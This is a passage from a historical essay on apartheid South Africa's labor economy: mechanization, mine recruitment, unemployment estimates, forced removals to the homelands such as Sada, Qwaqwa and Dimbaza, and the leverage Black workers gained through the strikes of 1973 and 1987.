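Knight's case studies suggest that rising wages caused some of this. The mines began raising pay in 1971, and Natal's sugar growers, who recruited from some of the same districts, decided to pay more than the mines. A cane cutter's basic wage rose from about 34 cents a day in 1969–70 to R1.75 in 1975–76. Machines and weedkiller that had been too expensive now saved money. One large estate used less than half as much labor for weeding in 1975 as in 1972, and cut its African workforce by a quarter in four years without producing less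 sugar.

One timber company doubled African wages in 1973 and then cut its African workforce by about 40 percent. Two men with chainsaws could do the work of twelve with handsaws, and one man with a front-end loader replaced 48 who had loaded railway trucks by hand. The company also increased the remaining workers' daily tasks by 20 to 30 percent. If everyone's pay doubled, the company was spending about a fifth more on wages for three fifths as many workers.

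Low wages would not have protected these jobs for good. Chainsaws and loaders were becoming cheaper and better, and coal mines had been replacing hand-loading with machines since the 1950s, when wages were still low. Higher pay sped up mechanization that was already under way. Employers had used the law to hold wages down for decades before pay rose, so in the early 1970s a modest investment could still replace many jobs.

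### What the factories wanted

Manufacturing had been the best hope for people leaving the land. Greenberg reports that factory employment grew by 5 percent a year between 1958 and 1967 but by only 3.3 percent a year over the next decade. Government planners expected 2.3 percent after that, which was slower than the labor force was growing. Companies were buying machinery instead. Across the economy, capital per worker grew by 2.4 percent a year in the 1960s and by 4.3 percent a year between 1970 and 1977.

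Factories with more machinery needed workers who could run it. Since the late 1950s, industrialists had campaigned against the rules that reserved skilled jobs for white people. Mhlongo writes in *Black Workers' Strikes in South Africa* that many of them trained Black workers anyway, and the government quietly allowed it. Manufacturers had long preferred settled workers, and by 1982 they were asking the homelands for little except night watchmen, temporary laborers and men for the foundries. An official in Lebowa told Greenberg, "Most requisitions that come here people know are not good."

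From 1968 the government allowed white-owned factories inside the homelands, but they did not make up for the lost jobs. *Bantustan Industrialisation* (Hirsch 1984) finds that they created far fewer jobs than the official targets. When Hirsch began his research in Ciskei in 1981, he doubted that even the development agencies saw factories as a solution to unemployment.

### The mines turn to the homelands

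In the early 1970s the gold mines were short of South African workers. Miners' real wages had barely changed between 1911 and 1971, and by 1951 factories were paying twice as much. The mines recruited more men abroad instead of raising pay. The table gives Knight's figures for African employment on the gold mines, in thousands.

| Year | South Africans | Foreigners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 166 | 152 | 318 |
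| 1946 | 126 | 179 | 305 |
| 1956 | 116 | 218 | 334 |
| 1972 | 85 | 296 | 381 |
| 1974 | 91 | 302 | 393 |

Knight suggested that fewer South Africans were working in the mines because men were staying at home in the hope of a factory job, where the higher pay made it worth waiting. Many people in the mining industry thought the homelands were running out of able-bodied men, and Knight found some truth in this too. The mines wanted fit men between about 18 and 40. Allowing for rest between contracts, he estimated that the rural homelands had between 185,000 and 296,000 men aged 20 to 39 to spare, fewer than the roughly 352,000 foreigners the mines employed. The country could therefore be short of young men for underground work and still have far more workers than jobs.

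In 1974 the government of Malawi withdrew about 100,000 miners after a plane crash. The same year, a coup in Portugal opened the way to independence for Mozambique, the other large foreign source of miners. Lacey reports that only 4,000 South African men without mining experience came forward that year. The mines had already begun to raise wages, and the government now let them recruit in white farming districts that it had closed to them. Foreigners made up just over 80 percent of the mines' workforce in 1973 and barely 40 percent in 1979.

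Accounts differ on why South African men came back to the mines. Knight, writing at the time, stressed pay. In a survey of about 240 men who did not work on the gold mines, many of them former miners, better pay was the most common answer to what might bring miners back. Lacey thinks men returned mainly because they had no other choice, since officials had closed their districts to other employers. The timing gives her some support, because the mines were still struggling to find local recruits in 1976, several years after wages began to rise. By then a world recession had made other jobs scarce. Higher pay probably made mining acceptable, and the lack of alternatives then made it desirable. In 1981 a recruiter in Transkei told an interviewer that a mineworker there was considered "a privileged person".

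By 1982, 300 to 500 men stood outside many of the mines' recruiting offices every morning, for perhaps 50 jobs. Recruiters had stopped touring the villages. Bad harvests had once sent more men to the mines, but the 1982 drought made almost no difference because nearly everyone who could work was already looking for a job. One official told Greenberg that when his office announced a large order for workers in King William's Town, the crowd "just flattened the fence".

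The mines could now choose whom to hire, and they preferred men they had employed before, so a young man who had never worked underground had little chance of getting a job. A miner who finished his contract in good standing received a re-engagement guarantee. Men with these guarantees made up about 80 percent of recruits in Transkei in 1974 and nearly 90 percent in 1978. In KwaZulu the share of newcomers fell from 42 percent in 1980 to 27 percent in 1981.

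The gold mines kept growing for a while, and employment passed half a million in the later 1980s. It then collapsed because the remaining ore lay deeper and cost more to dig. By the early 2020s only about 100,000 jobs were left. Machines were not the main reason, since most equipment did not work well in the narrow, uneven seams of hard rock where gold lies. Coal was much easier to mechanize. A miner at an old coal mine where men loaded by hand produced about 70 tonnes a month, compared with 250 tonnes in an ordinary mechanized mine and 1,000 in a new open-cast one. The share of South African coal loaded by hand fell from about 95 percent in 1955 to 40 percent in 1975.

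### How many people had no work?

Economists agreed that unemployment rose throughout the 1970s, but not on how high it was. The table shows the main estimates that Greenberg collected.

| Estimate | Group covered | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| P. J. van der Merwe | White farms and towns | 6.1% (1969) | 10.9% (1976) |
| P. J. van der Merwe | Homelands | 32,000 people (1970) | 396,000 people (1976) |
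| Lieb Loots | Towns | 9.5% (1970) | 23.1% (1977) |
| Charles Simkins | Whole country | not given | 22.4% (1977) |
| Government planners | Whole country | 10.6% (late 1970s) | 21.9% (projected for 1987) |

Much of the disagreement was about farming in the homelands. Van der Merwe, a senior official in the state's labor institutions, began with the 1970 census and called his results a minimum. Simkins also counted people who worked on a family plot that was far too small to keep them busy. He arrived at 2.3 million people without enough work, almost all of them Black. His figure is the better estimate of how many people needed a job, because a tiny plot did not feed a family.

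The main figure for the 1980s is the planners' projection that unemployment among Africans would be above 26 percent by 1987, assuming economic growth of 3.6 percent a year. Actual growth was slower, so the projection was more likely too low than too high.

### People with town rights come first

Rising unemployment made the right to live in a town more valuable, and the government had argued for years over whether to keep it. After police killed 69 protesters at Sharpeville in March 1960, the main business organizations asked the government to give settled townspeople more freedom, hoping to win the support of what they called a "loyal middle-class type Bantu". Posel shows that the department in charge of African affairs instead hoped to abolish residence rights and make white employers less dependent on African workers. By October it had drafted a harsher bill. The rights survived. In 1979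 the Riekert Commission, which the government had appointed to review its labor controls, returned to an approach much like the one business had wanted.

The commission proposed letting people with residence rights change jobs without reporting to a labor bureau and, if they had approved housing, move to another town with their families. In return, the government would tighten control over everyone else. It introduced a fine of R500 for employers who hired unregistered workers. Hindson argued that the aim was to divide African workers into a settled urban group, with something to lose, and a rural group that the state could shut out. He doubted that it would work, because employers would still be tempted to hire desperate people without papers.

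The reforms hurt people in the homelands, at least those looking for legal work. Officials told employers to hire locally whenever possible, and often refused to let them hire migrants on the grounds that the migrants had nowhere to live. Call-in cards stopped working for some men who had gone back to the same job every year. Lacey estimates that 5.3 million Africans had urban rights, and concludes that their gains came at the expense of the majority who did not.

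### Reserve army or surplus population?

Marx's reserve army of labor consists of people without jobs whom employers can still call on, and whose availability holds wages down. A surplus population consists of people whom employers would not hire even in a boom, at any wage they could live on. Both groups may be equally poor, but employers benefit from a reserve army, so they have a reason to want it kept alive and healthy. They have no such reason to care about a surplus population.

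Lacey considered the people of the homelands part of the reserve army of labor. She called them "an integral part of the workforce" and rejected the idea that they were marginal and unemployable, because the state had gone to great trouble to register them, sort them and reserve them for particular employers. Legassick and Wolpe had taken a similar view in a 1976 article, which described the homelands as places for holding and controlling the workers whom mechanized industry no longer needed all the time.

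Some of Lacey's evidence counts against her. The economy was booming in 1981, and if homeland residents had been a reserve army, employers should have hired more of them. She reports that the boom barely affected recruitment in the homelands, and that registrations of workers had fallen by more than 850,000 in five years. She also writes that the urban unemployed had become the main reserve army for industry. If so, most people in the homelands were no longer a reserve army, except for mines and farms.

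The fall of 850,000 probably overstates the loss of jobs. Bureaus registered contracts, so if miners signed longer contracts, as a recruiter said they were doing, registrations would fall even with the same number of men at work. The fall was uneven. At the Port Natal board, which covered the Durban area, registrations rose from about 336,000 in 1979 to 368,000 in 1981, although the board took fewer people from outside Natal. Many of those workers lived in homeland townships within daily commuting distance of the city. Across the country, about 740,000 people commuted from the homelands in 1981. If all of them had registered jobs, they held well over half of the 1.16 million that the bureaus recorded for homeland workers. The boom may have helped people near the cities while doing almost nothing for those farther away.

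Another problem with using the boom as a test is that an employer who did not hire someone from a remote district may have wanted him but been unable to get permission. The number of people who found illegal work in the cities suggests that permission was often the obstacle. A fairer test is whether people found jobs once the legal barriers were removed. Parliament repealed the pass laws in 1986, and unemployment remained very high after 1994. Even this test is imperfect, because the economy was weak in those years and people in remote districts were still far from the jobs.

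Wages are also evidence of whether the unemployed were a reserve army that employers could use to keep pay down. African wages in urban industry rose about fourfold in money terms between 1970 and the early 1980s, according to Greenberg, while unemployment was rising too, so people waiting in the homelands did little to restrain factory pay. On farms, however, casual workers who commuted from the homelands earned between 50 cents and R1 a day, which Lacey attributes to the number of people competing for the work.

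A person can fit both definitions when wages are this low. In 1982, a woman living near the Lebowa border told an interviewer that she and her children picked tomatoes for a farmer who paid them in tomatoes. She belonged to his reserve army because he could call on her at any time and replace her with others. But he did not pay a wage anyone could live on, and he might have hired no one if he had had to pay one. She also said there was no work for the men in her settlement and that "even the farmer doesn't want them", which suggests that they were part of the surplus population.

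A group therefore belongs to the reserve army if employers hire more of its members when business is good, rehire those they have laid off, and pay less where more of its members are looking for work. Employers may also lobby for access to the group or for its upkeep. By this test, experienced miners and commuters near the cities were a reserve army in the early 1980s. In 1982 a recruiter for the state steel company came to Maluti, in Transkei, for 300 experienced workers, and more than a thousand former employees turned up. Most went home without a job, but the company had hired them before and might do so again.

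Young men with no work record, older people and most women in remote districts were much closer to being a surplus population. The tribal bureau at Maluti could go for months without a requisition from Umtata, the capital of Transkei. An official in Lebowa said "99.99 percent" of requisitions were for men. Jeremy Seekings and Nicoli Nattrass made a similar distinction in *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa* (2005) between unemployed people who have friends or relatives with jobs and an "underclass" who do not. Employers often hire through their existing workers, so someone without such connections may stay unemployed even when there are vacancies.

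Employers' lobbying is harder to interpret. The farmers' union and the Chamber of Mines had pressed for labor controls for most of the century. By the late 1970s, the farmers' union was telling the Riekert Commission that the labor bureaus were of little value to it, and the mines had also stopped defending the system. Employers may have lost interest because they needed fewer workers, or because they had so many applicants that they no longer needed the state to send them any. In the second case, people in the homelands were still useful to them.

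People could also move from one group to the other without doing anything differently. The man at Sada whose book was marked for farm work had a job for about half of every year. In his first years there, he could find work on the roads or for the government after the harvest. By 1980 those jobs had gone to other people, and he told an interviewer that after the farmers had finished with him he had to "just starve for the six months".

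## What the state did with people it classed as unproductive

Sada, where this man went hungry for half of every year, was one of many settlements the state laid out in the homelands from the early 1960s. Officials started it in 1963 on former mission land in Ciskei, with people they had moved from the nearby town of Whittlesea. Evans's *Resettlement and the Making of the Ciskei Bantustan, South Africa, c.1960-1976*, an article based partly on interviews with residents, reports that at least 2,700 people lived there by October 1966, most of them women, children and old people. The government had decided that such people did not belong in the towns. In 1980 the share of residents over 64 was twice the national average.

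### The 1967 circular

*A Survey of Race Relations, 1967* recorded the National Party's view that Africans were in the "white" areas only for the work they did there. By that reasoning, anyone who stopped working there should leave. In General Circular 25 of 1967, the Department of Bantu Administration and Development turned this view into instructions for its officials.

Cosmas Desmond, a Franciscan priest, summarized the circular in his book *The Discarded People*. *The Discarded People by Cosmas Desmond (1971)* (Aitchison, 2012) reproduces part of the summary. Officials were to send people to the homelands who included the old, the unfit, widows, and women with dependent children, as well as doctors, lawyers, traders and industrialists who were "not essential for serving their compatriots in the European areas". The list included doctors, who were productive in the ordinary sense, because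 the department was sorting people by their usefulness to white employers, and Black doctors with Black patients were of little use to them.

The department also had to decide how these people would live. Pensioners could keep drawing their pensions, and officials could add rations. If a widow was fit to work but had no income, officials had to either find her a job or feed her. In Desmond's summary, feeding her was "an undesirable principle", to be avoided as far as possible. Officials were to give such women work "no matter of how inferior a nature", such as cleaning streets, weeding sidewalks, watering trees and tidying cemeteries, for no more than R5 a month.

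For comparison, a family of two adults and three children needed R53 a month in 1967 to reach the poverty datum line, according to the physiologist John Reid in *Some Implications of Inequality* (Randall, ed., 1971). Living costs were probably lower in a rural settlement than in a city, but R5 was less than a tenth of the line.

Historians often illustrate the policy with another phrase, "superfluous appendages", meaning the wives, children and other dependents of African workers. They usually attribute it to the National Party politician G. F. van L. Froneman. The circular is better evidence of policy than a politician's remark because officials had to follow it.

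### Who had to move

The largest group of people the state moved came from white-owned farms. *Population relocation and the law* (Haysom and Armstrong, 1984) explains how the law made it possible to remove them. From the 1960s the government abolished labor tenancy district by district, and in 1979 it outlawed the practice everywhere. After 1969 it issued no new licenses for "squatters", its word for African families who lived on a white-owned farm without working for the owner. Labor control boards also made farmers dismiss workers they did not immediately need. A dismissed worker lost the right to his house, and if he stayed he became a squatter. Farmers used these rules to get rid of people who were old, injured or, in their view, "cheeky".

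Evicted families had little protection. Courts could not halt a removal even when the order behind it was invalid, but a family could claim compensation afterward. The state had to resettle only those who could reasonably have expected to stay where they were. For everyone else, officials merely had to "endeavour" to find a place or a job.

The second-largest group came from the towns. Police enforced the pass laws more heavily as unemployment rose, and increasingly against women. Mare's *Population Removals* gives 197,760 pass-law arrests in the main urban areas in 1976 and 272,887 in 1978. The number of women arrested nearly doubled, from about 24,700 to 48,000. Evans describes police rounding up households, sometimes at gunpoint, and ordering them onto government trucks and trains without telling them where they were going. Some families had to pay for the journey, up to $250 a truckload,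 according to Cultural Survival. Men who qualified for contract work soon left the settlements, and many never came back to their families.

The state also removed people from "black spots", its term for land that Africans owned in areas it considered white. Many owners had bought their farms before the 1913 Act. Kwapitela, in the foothills of the Drakensberg, had 67 households in 1979, most of them tenants of the owner's descendants. They grew crops and grazed animals, and more than half of their wage earners worked nearby. In July 1981 officials arrived with 80 trucks and took everyone to a settlement 70 kilometers away that the government had named Compensation. Each family got a small site with a tin latrine and a one-room tin hut, but the settlement had no fields, grazing land or buses to the nearest jobs.

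The households from Kwapitela received R516 each on average. Families who were moved to Limehill, in Natal, in the late 1960s had received R143. Only an owner who lost more than 20 morgen (about 17 hectares) had a right to land in exchange. Smaller owners could get cash, which was of limited use because hardly any land in the homelands was for sale. Tenants received money only for their houses, trees and other improvements.

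People at Kwapitela had largely supported themselves until the removal took away most of their means of doing so. Such losses were common, and Cultural Survival reports that moving halved the income of most families. The policy therefore created some of the dependent people it was supposed to deal with.

Mare noted that employers hardly complained about removals, but did complain loudly about taxes and shortages of skilled workers. He concluded that the people being moved were surplus labor or "unproductive". He was probably right about most of the women, old people and farm tenants. But employers also had no reason to complain about removals that left them with the same workers, and many kept theirs. By Mare's figures, the number of people commuting from the homelands rose from 290,000 in 1970 to 638,000 in 1976. Some of these commuters had kept their jobs when their homes were moved across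 a homeland boundary.

The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, found that 79 percent of the former farm residents at Sada had left the farms "nominally of their own free will". Evans thinks this is weak evidence that they chose freely, since many left because they expected eviction. Officials also promised some of them a "land of milk and honey". But some younger adults had their own reasons for going, including schools for their children and a house away from their parents.

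### How many people?

The Surplus People Project began in 1979 and surveyed households as part of its research on removals (DataFirst, *Surplus People Project Survey 1980-1981*, 2016). It estimated that the state had moved about 3.5 million people since 1960. Evans gives 2.5 million for the settlements in and around the homelands between 1960 and 1980. The project's breakdown by type of removal, which Haysom and Armstrong reproduce for 1960 to 1982, shows that the two totals are compatible.

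| Type of removal | People |
|---|---|
| From white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| From black spots and through changes to homeland boundaries | 614,000 |
| From towns | 730,000 |
| **Subtotal** | **2,473,000** |
| Under the Group Areas Act | 834,000 |
| **Total of these categories** | **3,307,000** |

The subtotal is almost the same as Evans's 2.5 million. The Group Areas Act divided towns by race, and the government used it mainly against Indian people and those it classified as "coloured", a category that included people of mixed ancestry. It generally moved them to another part of town rather than to a homeland. The remaining 200,000 or so probably include people moved to make way for dams, railways and military sites, which Mare also mentions as reasons for removals. Evans's estimate is therefore the right one for people sent to the homelands.

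The figure for farms is the least certain. Evans's article on Ciskei cites estimates by the sociologist Mike Morris that add up to about 1.4 million tenants evicted between 1960 and 1974, more than the project counted over a longer period. Many evicted families first tried another farm or a black spot instead of going straight to a homeland, and some later had to move again. This may explain part of the difference.

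The government could also put people in a homeland without moving them. In 1977 it redrew the boundary of KwaZulu to include KwaMashu, a township of some 200,000 people outside Durban. Residents stayed in their houses but lost their section 10 rights and became commuters. Through removals, boundary changes and births, the homelands' share of the African population grew from 39.5 percent in 1960 to 54 percent in 1980. Simkins found that the share of people living in towns had not risen in twenty years. The Christian Science Monitor's *South Africa's Archipelago; Where people are 'dumped'* presented this as evidence that the state was holding back normal migration to the cities. In the early 1980s the Surplus People Project estimated that another 1.8 million people still faced removal.

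### Qwaqwa

Qwaqwa's population grew almost seventeenfold, from 24,000 in 1970 to 400,000 in 1982. On its original land, density rose from about 170 people per square mile to 2,800. A document on South African History Online gives a much higher starting figure of 144,060 Southern Sotho in the homeland, with another 1,309,294 in white areas. Together, these figures cover the entire group the government had assigned to Qwaqwa, so the first probably includes people living in other homelands.

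Most of the newcomers had lived on white-owned farms in the Orange Free State, often nearby. Farmers there needed fewer tenants, and the pass laws kept the families out of the towns. The homeland's leader, Chief Mopeli, welcomed them whatever language they spoke. He had an interest in doing so, because his government handed out the building sites and gained influence as more people came to depend on it.

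Some had already been unwelcome in another homeland. The district of Thaba Nchu belonged to Bophuthatswana, whose government favored Tswana people and persecuted Sotho speakers. Many of those who left went to Onverwacht, a few miles away, which had been empty grassland in May 1979. Within a few years Murray found more than 100,000 people living there in shacks and tents among rows of numbered toilets. They called it Botshabelo, which means "place of refuge". There was almost no work, but families could live there without fear of pass raids or eviction by a farmer.

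Evans calls Qwaqwa "effectively a rural ghetto". In remote settlements like those in Qwaqwa, households lived on money sent home by migrant workers and on seasonal work for white farmers. The farmers could still get workers at harvest time, but no longer had to house the workers' families for the rest of the year.

### Dimbaza

The state established Dimbaza, also in Ciskei, in the mid-1960s. It sent released political prisoners there, along with people it had removed from towns and farms. Evans describes families arriving at such places to find crowded one-room houses that barely kept out the weather, with no running water, sanitation or health care. Many depended on meager government rations and soup kitchens. Babies died of malnutrition and of diseases spread by dirty water.

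Desmond made these conditions known abroad. According to a tribute by Abahlali baseMjondolo, a movement of South African shack dwellers, he had been the priest at Maria Ratschitz, a mission in Natal whose residents the state moved to Limehill. The Christian Institute, a South African church group, published his book in 1970, and the Penguin edition of 1971 caused an international scandal. The government served him with a banning order, which made it illegal to publish his work in South Africa. The publishers of Randall's collection had to remove its final paper, which Desmond had written on resettlement, and printed a short note in its place.

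The documentary *Last Grave at Dimbaza* reached audiences around the world in 1974. Its final scenes, as Desai describes them in *Social justice activist to the last breath*, show children's graves, some marked with plastic feeding bottles, and a row of empty graves dug in advance. The narrator says that during the hour the film has lasted, police have arrested 60 people under the pass laws and 60 children have died of malnutrition.

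The arrest figure is plausible, since it comes to about 525,000 a year and the courts heard an average of 450,000 influx control cases a year in the 1970s. The film's national figure for child deaths from malnutrition is far too high. It would mean 525,000 deaths a year, when South Africa's entire African population was about 15 million in 1970. The graves are still good evidence that many children died at Dimbaza.

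The government responded to the criticism by building more houses in the homelands and encouraging factories there. Dimbaza became its showcase. The factories were mostly foreign-owned and received generous subsidies. High unemployment and weak legal protection allowed them to pay very low wages. Even so, textile factories in particular gave women in the homelands a rare chance to earn money of their own.

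The jobs did not last. Desai reports that the owners abandoned the factories as the state cut subsidies and protective tariffs. Employers had come to Dimbaza because the government paid them to, and few wanted its workers without that payment. The factories were therefore closer to state support for residents than to a recovery in demand for their labor. They were also a response to publicity, so settlements that no film crew had visited were less likely to benefit.

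### Citizenship as a way to shed duties

Taking away people's citizenship gave the government an argument for owing them less. Connie Mulder, the minister responsible for the homelands, told Parliament in February 1978 that once every Black person had become a citizen of some independent homeland, Parliament would no longer have a moral obligation to accommodate them politically.

Mulder was talking about political rights, but the change also affected work and residence. Haysom and Armstrong explain that a citizen of an "independent" homeland no longer had a right to look for work in South Africa. People who already had section 10 rights could keep them, but others could no longer earn them through ten years with the same employer. Officials could also deport these citizens without going to court. By 1984 this applied to about eight million people.

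The government pressed people to accept homeland citizenship before independence too. Parents who registered a birth in the "white" areas had to name a homeland for the child. African traders and professionals had to name one for themselves before they could apply for business premises. According to another document on South African History Online, in April 1976 the minister M. C. Botha promised Swazi people who took homeland citizenship better treatment in housing, jobs and influx control.

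Ministers had been planning for this since at least 1967, when one of them predicted that "international agreements" with independent homelands would eventually replace many of the laws on African workers. Under such agreements, a worker who lost his job or grew too old to work would be a foreigner going home. The homeland's government would then have to look after him, even if it had almost no money.

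Winterveld was a vast informal settlement northwest of Pretoria, just inside Bophuthatswana. Many residents worked or sought work in Pretoria, and most were not Tswana. South Africa treated them as Bophuthatswana's responsibility, while Bophuthatswana regarded them as foreigners and did little for them. A newspaper report in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive, describes a campaign by Bophuthatswana to drive out nearly a million non-Tswana people. White officials had ordered many of them out of Pretoria a few years earlier. If they returned to Pretoria, the police could arrest them and send them to a homeland again.

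### Who paid for the homelands

Homeland governments relied on money from Pretoria because they collected little tax. Most residents earned little, and the mines and factories were elsewhere. Cultural Survival reports that income per person inside the homelands was a tenth of the South African average and that no homeland produced even 1 percent of the country's output.

In May 1967, according to Hansard, Parliament debated a budget of R32.7 million for the Department of Bantu Administration and Development and a further R50.3 million in loan funds. Judging by the growth rate in Simkins's figures, about 6.4 million people lived in the homelands that year. If the department had spent both amounts entirely on them, each person would have received about R13 for the year, or just over R1 a month. Reid's poverty line works out at more than R10 a month for each member of a family of five.

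This comparison is rough because other departments also spent money in the homelands, on schools for instance, and the department used part of its budget to administer Africans in the towns. But even a budget several times as large would have left others to pay most of the cost of living.

Pretoria was paying for cooperation as well as survival, and much of the money that did arrive went to the homeland governments. They hired civil servants and built capitals, and their development corporations helped a small group of well-connected people into business. Chiefs collected levies from residents and controlled access to land, building sites and migrant contracts. Evans finds that in Sada and Ilinge, another settlement in Ciskei, officials used housing to win limited and temporary compliance, especially from former farm residents who had nowhere else to go.

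Households in the settlements lived mainly on what migrants sent home. Those without a migrant's wage depended on seasonal farm work, odd jobs building and maintaining the settlement, rations, charity and state pensions. They had to buy most of what they ate, since more than half of the homelands' food came from outside. Many younger women who could not get legal contracts ignored the pass laws and looked for work in the towns.

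Relatives supplied most of the care. Anthony Barker, a doctor who ran a hospital at Nqutu in Zululand, wrote in Randall's collection that the extended family had always taken in widows, neglected children and the mentally ill. He thought migrant labor was destroying this family system by keeping fathers and brothers away for months at a time. The state was sending more dependent people into communities that had already lost many of the adults who could have supported them.

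The state usually provided the bare minimum for people it classed as unproductive and otherwise neglected them. In most new settlements it provided a site, a hut or tent and a latrine, and sometimes a water tap and rations. It left the rest to relatives and charity. Services improved in many places during the 1970s, but they never caught up with the number of people arriving.

### What is known about deaths

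Nobody knows how many people died because of the removals. The state did not keep reliable records of African births and deaths in rural areas, and it made independent investigation difficult. In February 1969 Helen Suzman, an opposition member of Parliament, asked the minister of health to appoint a committee to investigate reports of sickness and deaths around Limehill. He refused, saying "the matter has already been investigated", according to Hansard. On the same day a deputy minister listed the white visitors who had received permits to enter the area. His department had just refused the Natal Citizens Association a permit, for what he called administrative reasons.

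South Africa had enough food. That same day, the minister of agriculture reported that about 7,300 gallons of skimmed milk a day had gone to waste in Johannesburg over the previous two months. Reid pointed out that the country exported maize in most years, and at a loss. People in the settlements went hungry because they had no money to buy food and the state was unwilling to give them much.

The best evidence on deaths is for babies. Cultural Survival reports that in some resettlement areas as many as 200 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday. According to the sociologist H. L. Watts in Randall's collection, the rate in one South African city in 1968 was 107 per 1,000 for Africans and 20 per 1,000 for white people. The 200 figure comes from the worst areas, so it cannot be applied to all 2.5 million people whom the state sent to the homelands.

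Infant mortality was also very high in parts of the reserves where people had lived for generations, so removals were not the only cause. Barker wrote that medical workers could reduce it from 350 per 1,000 to about 70 with "comparatively little energy". If he was right, basic care could have saved about 130 of every 1,000 babies born in the worst settlements.

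## What power the excluded population had, and how the homelands ended

Most people in the settlements had no way to make officials provide food or clinics, and no vote for the Parliament that controlled the money. Yet in April 1994 they voted in a national election on the same terms as everyone else. Explaining this change requires knowing what leverage they had. Leverage here means the ability to harm the interests of those in power, for example by striking, voting, resisting or damaging their reputation abroad.

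Black South Africans had several kinds of leverage. Many were workers whom employers could not easily replace. They also made up a large majority of the population, could organize, had supporters in other countries, and could take advantage of disagreements among white politicians. Only the first kind of leverage required a job, so in principle people whom nobody wanted to hire still had the rest.

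Some Afrikaner nationalists, whom Posel (1988) calls "purists" in *The Construction of Apartheid, 1948-1961*, had worried about workers' leverage since the 1940s. The number of Africans in manufacturing had more than doubled between 1935 and 1945, to about 246,000, and by 1945 about 40 percent of African industrial workers belonged to a union. The purists thought that white dependence on African workers would eventually make those workers strong enough to overthrow white rule. They wanted to limit the number of Africans working in "white" areas, speed up mechanization, bring in white immigrants and move Africans to the reserves.

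Farmers and business owners in the National Party preferred to keep the workers and control them with a stronger state. This view had more influence in the 1950s, and the economy continued to depend on African labor. The purists favored machines because they expected workers to lose their power once employers could do without them.

### Workers whom employers needed

On 9 January 1973, workers at a brick and tile factory outside Durban went on strike, and thousands of others soon followed. *Fifty years ago, women led the Durban mass strikes* (Cottle, 2024) counts 160 strikes and 61,410 workers in Natal between January and March. A summary published with Maré's *Strikes in Durban, 1973* puts the number of strikers at nearly 100,000, about half of the Africans employed in Durban. Employers often failed to report strikes, so the lower figure may be incomplete.

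Cottle traces the strike wave back to 1971, when 23,000 garment workers in Durban, most of them Indian women, won a 20 percent raise after a two-day strike. Companies were profitable and did not want to stop production. He argues that strikers are strongest when they unite across occupations, or when they include people whom a factory cannot run without, such as semi-skilled machine operators, of whom textile mills had many. Some mills were in the homelands or near their borders, and women migrants in the industry often lived together in dormitories, where they could organize. Newspapers rarely recorded strikers' sex, so Cottle partly infers the women's role from who worked in the mills.

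The government responded with concessions as well as arrests. *Surrender without Defeat* (Giliomee 1997), a study of why Afrikaners gave up power, reports that the prime minister, John Vorster, told employers to treat Black workers as "human beings with souls". In 1979 the government stopped reserving skilled jobs for white people and let Black unions into the official bargaining system. Giliomee connects these changes to a shortage of white workers for skilled jobs. White people made up about 20 percent of the population until 1960 but 15 percent by 1985.

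The legal unions became the best-organized part of the opposition, although ministers had expected them to stay out of politics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 1990) put total union membership at 2.5 million, or about 35 percent of the workforce. After 1985 the government severely restricted the main political organizations, and *South African Black Trade Unions as an Emerging Working-Class Movement* describes how unions that had begun with their own members' concerns moved to the front of the opposition. In 1987 the largest federation, COSATU, ran a campaign for a living wage. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Black Unions Lead Fight Against Apartheid* reported that COSATU also became a rallying point for the United Democratic Front (UDF), a coalition of 750 anti-apartheid groups.

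### The 1987 mine strike

The National Union of Mineworkers' strike over pay in August 1987 showed the limits of this leverage. The miners seemed well placed because gold earned about half of the country's foreign exchange, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa mine strike is also test of political wills*. The union claimed that more than 340,000 of about 600,000 Black miners stopped work. The Chamber of Mines said no more than 240,000 did, but admitted that the strike had effectively shut about a third of the mines.

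The Los Angeles Times' *Mineworkers' Strike Ends in S. Africa* gives estimates of the losses, which were up to $15 million a day in revenue for the companies and at least $2.5 million a day in wages for the strikers. The companies therefore lost as much as six times what the strikers did, but they could hold out for longer. The union had no known strike fund, and the law allowed employers to dismiss people even for striking legally. According to *NUM strengthened by strike*, the companies issued dismissal notices to some 75,000 miners. IndustriALL, an international union federation, reports that they fired about 50,000.

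The union called off the strike after three weeks. Nine miners had died. The union had demanded a 30 percent raise but accepted the 15 to 23 percent that the companies had introduced before the strike, with slightly better vacation pay and death benefits. It lost on wages, but it survived, and it had kept hundreds of thousands of people on strike for that long. The Christian Science Monitor wrote in *Striking miners' retreat deals setback to black activism in S. Africa* that "Black power has challenged white power - and lost." An executive of Anglo American, the company that lost most, said afterward that he hoped both sides would recognize "their inevitable interdependence".

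Unemployment in the homelands weakened the miners' leverage, because the companies could replace any one miner as long as hundreds of men were waiting outside the recruiting offices. A dismissed migrant also had to leave the mine. During a smaller strike in 1985, the Marievale gold mine sent 300 men back to the homelands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Black Mine Union Ends Strike in South Africa*. Miners still had some leverage because experience mattered underground. Anglo American promised to rehire as many of the dismissed men as it could, which suggests that replacing them all would have been difficult.

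### The force of numbers

Africans had been a majority throughout the twentieth century, so their numbers alone cannot explain why white rule ended when it did. Their numbers mattered more as the white share of the population fell, because the government relied on white people for its senior officials, many of its skilled workers and all of its conscripts.

People from the homelands also had power through their numbers, even without organizing. So many moved to the towns illegally, looking for work or somewhere to live, that they overwhelmed the officials who enforced the pass laws. Giliomee calls this a "silent revolution". Africans made up half of the urban population by the mid-1980s, and Parliament repealed the pass laws in 1986.

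This may be the best example of excluded people changing a law by their own actions. But it took decades, and many of them could stay in town only because someone there was willing to employ them. Evans notes that the government kept restricting movement in other ways after the repeal.

### Resistance inside the homelands

The best-known rural revolt took place in Pondoland, in eastern Transkei, in 1960. Mpondo villagers rejected the chiefs who cooperated with the new Bantu Authorities and the policies those chiefs enforced. The government crushed the revolt and introduced emergency powers, which were still in force in Transkei in the 1980s. Three years after the revolt, it went ahead with self-government under the chiefs.

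Part of the villagers' weakness was economic. Govan Mbeki was an organizer for the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement. His study of Transkei, *South Africa* (1964), described the reserves as places whose "chief export is labour". A later edition cites a 1980 government study which found that more than half of Transkei households lived on £40 or less a month in cash, and that over 90 percent of this cash came from migrants. A rural revolt could threaten chiefs and officials, but it could not disrupt much production because there was little locally. If migrants had stayed home to join in, their families would have lost most of their income.

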